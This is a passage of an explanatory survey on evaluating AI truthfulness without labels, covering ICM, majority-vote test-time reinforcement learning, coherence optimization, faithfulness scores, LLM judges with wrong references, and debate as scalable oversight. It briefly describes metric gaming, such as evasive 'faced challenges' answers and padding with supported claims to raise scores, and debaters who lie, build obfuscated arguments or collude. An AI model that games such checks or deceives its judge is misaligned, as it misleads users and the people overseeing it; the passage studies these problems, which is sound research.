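where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same question are both labeled true. Without this penalty, the search can end with the same label on every claim, since such labels are easy to predict.

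A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with logical ties to claims that already have labels. The search can also return to a labeled claim and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of all the others.
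4. If this creates a contradiction between two claims, try every consistent pair of labels for them and choose the pair with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often for large drops and late in the search. This helps the search escape from a poor set of labels.

The labels then serve as training data for the model. The table shows the resulting accuracy, with CCS for comparison.

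| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts: which author is male? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The supplied labels were correct, except for Alpaca, where they came from individual human raters. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught well. Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake, so they repeated the work with the labels removed from the files, and a coauthor replicated the results with separate code.

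They also used ICM labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, so the comparison doesn't directly measure whether their answers were true.

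ICM can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connects a poem's quality with the sun.

Its mistakes may also be hard to notice. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with correct labels to which they had randomly added the same number of errors. ICM's labels gave better results, and the researchers think this is because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the wrong labels probably fit that understanding too, and the model would easily predict them from the other labels.

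### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning turns majority voting into a training signal. The version that Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced repeats these steps:

1. Draw 64 answers to a question from the model.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Take 32 of the answers and give each a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.
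4. Adjust the weights so that rewarded answers become more probable, then continue with the updated model.

The table shows how often a single answer was right before and after training on each test's questions but not their answers. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
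| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
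| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics are large. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right more often than the original model's majority votes, and on MATH-500 the trained model did almost as well as one trained with the correct answers. Training on one test also improved results on the others.

Zuo and colleagues explain the success on AIME by what they call a "Lucky Hit". At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. This happened most of the time because the model's wrong answers were so scattered.

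This explains why wrong labels do limited damage, but not how the model learns the right answer to a question with a wrong label. Suppose the right answer is 1936, but only one of ten samples says so, while three say 1932 and the other six give six different wrong years. Those six samples correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct. But the only answer that does get a reward is 1932, which is wrong. Any improvement on such a question has to come from what the model learns on other questions.

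A model trained on its own consistency may partly be learning how to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at any of the next three levels of difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. Poor mathematics alone would not explain why the model did worse on easier problems, so it probably also learned to stop and state its answer clearly.

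Results on GPQA Diamond range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. Each question has only four options, so wrong answers can't scatter much, and Bahuguna found that voting often backfired on this test.

If a wrong answer starts with a small lead, training can make the model give it almost every time. Suppose a model answers 1932, the wrong year, in 45% of samples, 1936 in 40% and other years in 15%. Assume that the vote always picks 1932 and that each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. After ten rounds, the model gives 1932 about 98% of the time and 1936 about 1.5% of the time. Semantic entropy falls from 1.01 nats to 0.11. A developer who rejects answers with entropy above 0.5 nats would reject the model's answer before training and accept it afterward, although the model has learned nothing about the bridge.

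*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's failure mode as this cycle, in which training rewards a popular false answer and so increases its share of the vote each round. It proposes verifying answers with tools, which can overturn a false majority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead treats an answer as correct only if it meets a strict consensus standard. This should help when the vote is close, as in the calculation above, but an error that the model makes in every sample would still pass.

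*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards all information about the samples except the winning answer, which may reflect a systematic bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) cites further reports of failure and collapse, and argues that the field lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

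### Conditions that standard tests leave out

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard tests make label-free methods look better than they are. In most of these tests, truth is the most prominent feature of the data, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test several methods on Llama 3.1 models.

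The methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, labels them again with those first labels in its prompt, and repeats the process. Earlier work had found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce. Canavan and colleagues also tested "easy-to-hard" training, which does use correct labels, but only for an easier task. They trained their probe on comparisons of numbers. They did not test ICM itself or rewards for majority answers.

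**Prominent features other than truth.** The models had to choose the better of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. One version of the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, so the context contained a premise that was false half the time. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

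The effect also appeared in data that nobody had altered to produce it. In one dataset, each political statement has uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. Developers who used such a method to check political claims could end up sorting them by political leaning instead of correctness.

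**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this case with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 AUROC. Easy-to-hard training doesn't use these examples, so their balance can't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

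CCS should have particular trouble with unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is correct, the version ending in the positive word is always the true one, so subtracting the averages removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. CCS and PCA did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were wrong, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised Canavan and colleagues and remains unexplained.

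**Questions without an answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give very high or low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the math solutions. The share is 50% if both kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the political claims all have nearly the same middling score. Some methods without correct labels for the task scored above 0.8 AUROC on the math, but none reached a 60% share, because their scores varied about as much among the political claims as among the math solutions.

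Canavan and colleagues then tried training a probe on both the CCS loss and labels from the easy task, hoping the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. They also tried combining 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or its accuracy on the easy task. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably across the three conditions. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only method to favor correctness over political leaning. An earlier remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts internal states into groups and normalizes each group separately, gave no appreciable improvement when the prompt mentioned the professor.

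Canavan and colleagues made the tests easier for probes trained without labels by using the correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant true. A developer who needs a label-free method doesn't have those answers, so they might also fail to notice that the method isn't working.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. They consider a model's answers to a whole set of questions together and define their coherence as

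χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the answers and P is the prior, usually a pretrained model. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, so coherent answers are ones that the model considers likely as a set. It also measures compression, since −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to record the answers with a code based on the model. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that predicts each answer from all the others, and not only from the earlier ones.

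Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the model answer it again, with the current answers to the other questions in the prompt. They tested a faster variant, which redraws many answers at once, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. On problems outside these sets, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

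A different experiment shows that answers can also converge on something irrelevant. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 12 scientific questions and four emotional messages, such as one from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, the model was answering the scientific questions in the style it used for the emotional messages. It called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest.

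Their main theorem concerns a learner that has some correct labels and many unlabeled questions. The learner looks for answers that fit the labels, with a penalty for incoherence. Let D be the distribution that the correct answers come from. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that holds with high probability. The part of this minimum that depends on the prior is proportional to

H(D) − KL(D ‖ P),

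where H(D) is the entropy of D and KL(D ‖ P) measures how far the prior P is from D. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the prior is as close to D as possible. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

They note that the theorem concerns worst cases, so the method with the best guarantee may not be the most accurate in practice. They have not compared their penalty with others. The theorem also requires labels. For training on coherence alone, they only conjecture that the two procedures are equivalent for the right number of unlabeled questions.

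Applying the theorem to pretrained models also requires an assumption about how truthfully people write. In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with answers drawn from D. If those answers are true, a pretrained model is close to D only to the extent that people write the truth. If D is instead what people write, accuracy means matching their writing, including their mistakes.

### Misconceptions that people keep repeating

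Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that their method would accept any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so much knowledge that most internally coherent falsehoods contradict its training data and so have low coherence from the start. Stronger reasoning should expose subtler contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth, and they accept that the method can fail, since it needs the true set of answers to be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior.

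This reply works well for a conspiracy theory that conflicts with thousands of ordinary documents. It is weaker for common misconceptions, because the training data contains them.

Results on TruthfulQA, which consists largely of such misconceptions, support the reply more than one might expect. ICM's labels led to 90.9% accuracy there, almost as high as the accuracy with correct labels. Llama's training data probably contained both the myths and their corrections, and a search for labels that fit together may have separated the two. The wording of the prompt can help too. When Farquhar and colleagues applied CCS and similar methods to TruthfulQA with Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for literal answers free of common myths.

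But TruthfulQA is a favorable test of the reply. It has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether its answers were in Llama's training data. It also includes only misconceptions that its creators knew were false, which usually means someone had corrected them in writing. An error that almost nobody has noticed can't appear in it. The mistake about aluminum that Tan and colleagues traced to web pages may be closer to the difficult case, since the model repeated it in every sample.

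A misconception can even be more coherent than a truth that the model finds more likely. People tend to copy a popular story with its details intact, while correct accounts may differ on minor points. Suppose a model answers two questions, when the bridge opened and when the ferry closed, and its training has left it with these probabilities:

| Answers | Probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1932, ferry 1932 (the popular story) | 40% | −1.32 |
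| Bridge 1936, ferry 1937 (the truth) | 35% | −1.51 |
| Bridge 1936, ferry in one of 25 other years | 1% each | −6.64 each |

The model gives a 60% probability that the bridge opened in 1936. The truth also meets Qiu and colleagues' condition, since the average coherence of answers drawn from this model is −2.72. But the most coherent pair of answers is still the popular story. One correct label for the opening year would rule out that story and make the truth the most coherent pair.

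## Scores for faithfulness to a source or a reference answer

A correct label for the bridge's opening year has to come from outside the model. Faithfulness checks look for it in a retrieved page, a supplied document or a reference answer. The score therefore depends on that text, including any mistakes in it.

### Counting supported claims

The most widely copied version of the faithfulness score comes from *Ragas*. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into one or more short claims, then decides which of them a reader could infer from the retrieved text. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

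Suppose the false page says that the bridge opened in 1932 and replaced an overcrowded ferry. A chatbot replies that the bridge opened in 1932, that it replaced a ferry, that the ferry was overcrowded and that the bridge cost $4 million. The page supports every claim except the cost, so the score is 3/4. The reply gets full credit for the wrong year and loses a quarter of the score for a cost that may be right.

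A smaller program can check the claims instead. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a variant that uses HHEM-2.1-Open, a classifier from the company Vectara. The classifier may use less computing power, but it still compares the claims with the same page.

A ratio can hide a single unsupported claim among many supported ones. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim scores 0.9. Some benchmarks therefore count the whole answer as unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported claim.

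People who label summaries don't seem to apply that rule consistently. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four collections. They tested whether people's verdicts on whole summaries were closer to the average of the models' sentence labels or to the lowest one. The average fitted better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported. A developer who tunes a checker to match such labels may teach it to overlook an isolated error.

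### How developers define their scores

Most documentation is clear that the comparison is with a text. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page of the tool's current documentation, defines the metric as "how factually consistent a response is with the retrieved context". The data company Databricks lists faithfulness and answer accuracy as separate scores, and only the second compares the answer with "ground truth". Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* warns that an answer can be unfaithful even when it "happens to be correct". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.)

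Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* is more confusing because it describes the same score as a comparison with "the provided ground truth context data". Ground truth normally means answers that somebody has verified, but here it means whatever text the developer's system supplied. An engineer who reads that description and sees a high score could easily conclude that the answers are true.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language of factual accuracy, describing Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark as a test of whether text is "factually accurate with respect to given context". The benchmark contains 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Models must not bring in outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document. One prompt that the researchers tested for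 the judges includes the sentence "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial."

The researchers checked that the requests were suitable and the documents readable, but they don't list any check of whether the documents were true, which makes sense for a test of grounding. For the separate test of answers from memory, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators verify each reference answer using the web.

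FACTS Grounding applies the all-or-nothing rule, which creates an incentive to say very little. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, but it doesn't explain why revenue fell. FACTS Grounding uses separate judgments to disqualify such evasive responses, which lowered models' scores by 1 to 5% in the first version.

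Measuring support is difficult. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges for the second version with human ratings of 320 responses. Their figures imply that people found 68 of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of these but also rejected 42 of the 252 grounded responses, while GPT-5 caught 46 and rejected 69. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, which reduces the influence of either one but can't remove errors they share.

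A newer model can also improve at answering from memory while getting worse at grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the memory test and 69.0% on the grounding test, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% and 74.2%. The leaderboard's overall score averages these two tests with two others, so it can rise while a model gets worse at staying within a document.

### Four answers about the bridge

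Suppose a user asks when the bridge opened, and the retrieved page gives 1932 instead of 1936. The table scores four possible answers.

| Answer | Claims the page supports | Claims that are true | All-or-nothing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | Faithful |
| "The bridge opened in 1936." | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Unfaithful |
| "The page gives 1932, but the bridge opened in 1936." | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Unfaithful |
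| "I can't say when the bridge opened." | No claims | No claims | Faithful, unless disqualified as evasive |

The only false answer gets the highest faithfulness score. The third answer is probably the most useful, because it gives the right year and tells the user about the conflict, but it scores 0.5 under the ratio and fails under the all-or-nothing rule. Padding the second answer with nine supported details about the towers and the toll would raise its ratio score from 0 to 0.9, a larger gain than the third answer gets from mentioning the conflict.

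The result can also depend on how the language model splits the answer into claims. "According to the page, the bridge opened in 1932" is both faithful and true, since the page gives that year. If the model drops "According to the page", the remaining claim is still faithful but false. Keeping attributions would let a system report a doubtful date without asserting it, although the user still wouldn't learn the right year.

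An answer with no claims gives 0/0, so a tool needs a convention for that case. Whether the answer should decline depends on what the developer asked for. If the instruction is to report what the page contains, declining is a failure because the page contains a date. Declining would be correct if the page had no date.

### Passages altered on purpose

If the page and the model's memory both give 1936, a developer can't tell from the answer which one the model used. Changing the year on the page solves this problem, but it also makes the false answer count as correct.

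Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, did this for 99,094 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. Their program works in four steps:

1. Collect 76,953 names, dates, numbers and other entities from Wikipedia passages, and sort them by type.
2. Find the entity in each passage that answers the question.
3. Replace it throughout the passage with a random entity of the same type, and record the replacement as the "faithful answer".
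4. Discard unsuitable results, such as passages that already contained the replacement.

For example, one question asks to whom the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The original answer is Saint Bernadette Soubirous. In the altered passage, Mary appeared to Kiyomori, so a model must answer "Kiyomori" to be faithful.

Ju and colleagues want to use the data to train models because they think ordinary training does not teach a model to favor the passage when it conflicts with memory. Their dataset also keeps the original passage and answer, so other researchers could use it to compare how a model behaves when given true and false passages.

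The replacements are sometimes absurd. One passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". A sensible reader would suspect an error, but a model that repeats it is marked correct. Ju and colleagues checked 200 samples and found the intended changes in all of them, but these samples came only from SQuAD. In an example they print from TriviaQA, the "faithful answer" is Sri Lanka although the passage shown still names the Maldives, so the label would be wrong whether judged against the passage or the facts.

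*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced PFaithBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when a passage lacks the necessary information. Each of its 3,344 items pairs a question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains that information. The prompt instructs the model to answer only from the passage and to write "I don't know" if the passage is insufficient.

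Suppose the passage about the bridge no longer gives an opening date, but the model uses its internal knowledge to answer 1936. On ordinary factual questions, the benchmark counts this as an error, which the researchers call internal knowledge leakage. They warn that leakage raises the risk of unsupported answers, particularly when the model's internal knowledge is outdated or wrong. Leakage generally increased with model size. Of the 39 models, 35 were substantially more likely to answer when they lacked enough information than to decline when they had enough.

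In 791 of the items, the passage contradicts real-world knowledge and the benchmark treats the passage's false answer as correct. Gemma-4-31B gave that answer 42% of the time, declined 13% of the time and gave another answer 45% of the time. With the original, true versions of these passages, the figures were 85%, 9% and 6%. Many of the other answers to the false passages were presumably true and came from memory, but the benchmark counts them as wrong.

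Zhang, Peng and colleagues also trained four models to answer when a passage was sufficient and decline when it wasn't. The training used ordinary factual questions and no deliberately false passages. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer before and after this training.

| Model | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% → 85.8% | 29.6% → 47.0% |
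| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7% → 85.7% | 18.2% → 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.6% → 81.3% | 36.9% → 40.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6% → 79.4% | 40.2% → 41.7% |

All four models became more likely to repeat a false passage. This was the main change in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, since it already handled true passages well. The training did achieve its purpose, and the models also became much better at declining to answer when information was missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found little effect on the general abilities of three of the models, but they tested mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, none of which would reveal a greater tendency to rely on a false document.

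Maynez and colleagues (2020) distinguished between whether the source supports a summary and whether the summary is true, so a summary can be judged on each separately. When passages are altered so that the answers they support are false, a model with a perfect score for support would have answered every question falsely. A developer who reports only support scores should say so.

### When the reference answer is wrong

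Many tests replace the document with a short reference answer. An LLM judge sees the question, the reference and a model's answer, and decides whether that answer is correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do when the reference is false.

The researchers took questions from four datasets, including SciQ. For each question, they prepared a true reference and a true answer, along with a false reference and a false answer that matched each other. The false answer either came from another question in the dataset (a "random swap") or was a believable one invented by GPT-5 (a "plausible swap"). The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge, so a judge that followed the false reference was going against that knowledge.

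Each judge graded both answers against both references. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the reference. With a false reference,

accuracy = ½ × (share of true answers marked wrong + share of false answers marked right).

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference, so a judge that scores higher with false references is wrong about the facts more often. The table shows how five of the thirteen judges handled the false references.

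| Judge | True answers marked wrong | False answers marked right | Agreement with the reference | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 32.1% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% | 64.9% |

GPT-5 does best on Lee and colleagues' measure because it marks true answers wrong and false answers right when the reference requires it. GPT-4o scores lower, but it also marked 85.5% of true answers wrong, nearly as many as GPT-5 did. It rejected most of the false answers too, so the gap between their scores comes almost entirely from the false answers. GPT-4o apparently accepted an answer only if it matched the reference and was also plausible, and with a false reference hardly any answer met both conditions.

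Other results also suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. When Lee and colleagues instead chose false references that a judge itself believed, its accuracy hardly changed. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason before its verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points. In one case, the reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected an answer that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the judge's job was to compare two answers, but its reasoning would have been a useful warning to someone maintaining the test that the reference was wrong.

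Mistakes in real datasets probably look more like the plausible swaps, which judges followed more often. When given these swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o marked 93.7% of true answers wrong and 60.5% of false answers right. A judge's knowledge therefore does little to protect against ordinary labeling errors.

Even a few wrong references can change which model looks best. Suppose 5% of a test's references are wrong and the judge always follows them. A model that answers every question truthfully scores 95%, while one that has learned the same mistakes, perhaps from the web pages that misled the reference writers, but otherwise answers correctly scores 100%.

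A judge can also write its own reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had judges answer each question first and then use that answer as the reference. This raised the correlation between a judge's ability to answer questions and its ability to grade answers by 0.35 on average. The stronger correlation helps developers choose a judge, because answering ability is easier to measure. But a judge that answers that the bridge opened in 1932 would grade against that year, even with no false page in its context.

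### Where faithfulness is the right target

If everything on a page is true, every claim that follows from it is also true, so a perfectly faithful answer is as reliable as the parts of the page it uses. The risk of error grows when an answer combines statements. If each statement on a page has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, an answer that combines five has about a 77% chance of being entirely right.

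Whether a model should follow the page depends on how accurate its answers would be without it. A model that gives the correct opening year for obscure bridges 30% of the time from memory should follow a page that is right 95% of the time. For a famous bridge, its memory may be more accurate than the page. A developer who can't tell the two kinds of question apart in advance may reasonably choose faithfulness to the page for both.

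Readers want a summary of an article to be faithful to it. They need to know what the author wrote, including any mistakes, and a summarizer that silently corrected a wrong date would misreport the article. A lack of support in the source can also be a useful sign that a claim is false, as it was for the summarization systems that Maynez and colleagues studied.

A model's memory is least useful for facts that changed after its training. If a city changes a bridge toll, a judge that relies on its memory will mark the new toll as an error. Lee and colleagues argue that judges should follow the reference partly for this reason. In their experiments, false references reduced accuracy least on questions about fast-changing facts, so the judges followed the reference most often where their own knowledge was most likely to be out of date.

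Faithfulness also helps when a reader will check the source. A lawyer who asks what a contract says can find the clause in the contract. An answer from memory may be right, but it gives the lawyer nothing to look up. This benefit also depends on the source being the authority on the question. A contract is the authority on what the parties agreed, but a web page about a bridge can be wrong about when it opened.

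Faithfulness scores also help developers work out whether the search or the model is at fault. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing retrieval systems, measures the quality of the retrieved text separately from the faithfulness and relevance of the answer. But when the page's author made the mistake, as with the bridge, a high faithfulness score does not reveal it.

Langfuse notes that the score needs no reference answers, so developers can run it on live traffic. If the average score on that traffic is 0.98, an average of about 2% of the claims in each answer are not supported by the retrieved pages, assuming the judge is accurate. To estimate how many claims are false, developers would also have to compare a sample of the pages with more reliable records, such as the city's account of the opening.

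## Debate before a judge

A faithfulness score gives nobody a reason to look for the city's account of the bridge's opening. Debate is meant to give two opposing AI systems that reason, because the one that is losing can gain by exposing an error. If a chatbot claims that the bridge opened in 1932, an opponent that knows the right year has a strong incentive to mention it. Whether the judge learns anything about the bridge depends on what the opponent knows and what the judge can check.

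### The game and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
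4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each debater better at winning.

After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument, in which each debater picks the best reply to the last statement, rather than every point for or against the two places. If both debaters play well, the result of that line is evidence of which side would win the whole argument.

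The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

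The debate in this example ends with a calculation the judge can do without trusting either debater. A debate about when the bridge opened cannot end this way, because nobody can calculate the date.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes one known difficulty, the obfuscated argument, in which a debater with the wrong answer builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning and the opponent has no short rebuttal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a particular statement is true, which makes it harder for the opponent to adapt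 its answer to the argument.

A debater can also be wrong without lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that experiments usually count a debater as lying if it defends the answer labeled wrong. If the debater sincerely believes that answer, it may argue just as well as its opponent. Their experiments used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favored. This suggests that deliberate lies are less persuasive, but a model that has learned the wrong year for the bridge would also be arguing for what it believes when it defends 1932, and would have the same advantage.

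### Premises that neither side disputes

When the material is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it. Debate then works only if what they reveal "cannot be a lie". For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

Their one full experiment followed this rule. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the two programs took turns choosing the pixels, and they could choose misleading ones but couldn't alter them. The program with the right digit won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if its opponent did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

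Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel. Alice may say that a particular pixel is green. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge assumes he concedes that she is right. A short debate can therefore settle many facts the judge never sees. But Bob's silence is evidence for Alice's claim only if he would have recognized a lie and gained by exposing it.

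Suppose a user asks why the bridge opened in 1932. One debater argues that the city wanted to replace an overcrowded ferry, and the other that it wanted more trade. Neither disputes the year, so the judge takes it as agreed, but perhaps neither debater knows when the bridge opened. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters to keep them equally strong, which also gives them the same parametric knowledge.

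A debater that does know the right year may still have no reason to mention it. If the judge must choose between the ferry and trade, and both answers assume 1932, then

P(ferry) / P(trade) = [P(1932) × P(ferry | 1932)] / [P(1932) × P(trade | 1932)] = P(ferry | 1932) / P(trade | 1932).

Evidence against the year 1932 makes both answers less likely in the same proportion, so it doesn't help either debater win.

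Under the original rules, debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could answer that the bridge opened in 1936 and that the question is mistaken. Many later experiments remove this option by giving the debaters two fixed answers. Irving and colleagues also warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, since they could then agree on lies that sound consistent. Competition prevents this collusion, but it exposes only the errors that one side benefits from pointing out.

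The judge's beliefs can also make a falsehood hard to refute. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already accepts, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, using several of them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

### Stories as the standard of truth

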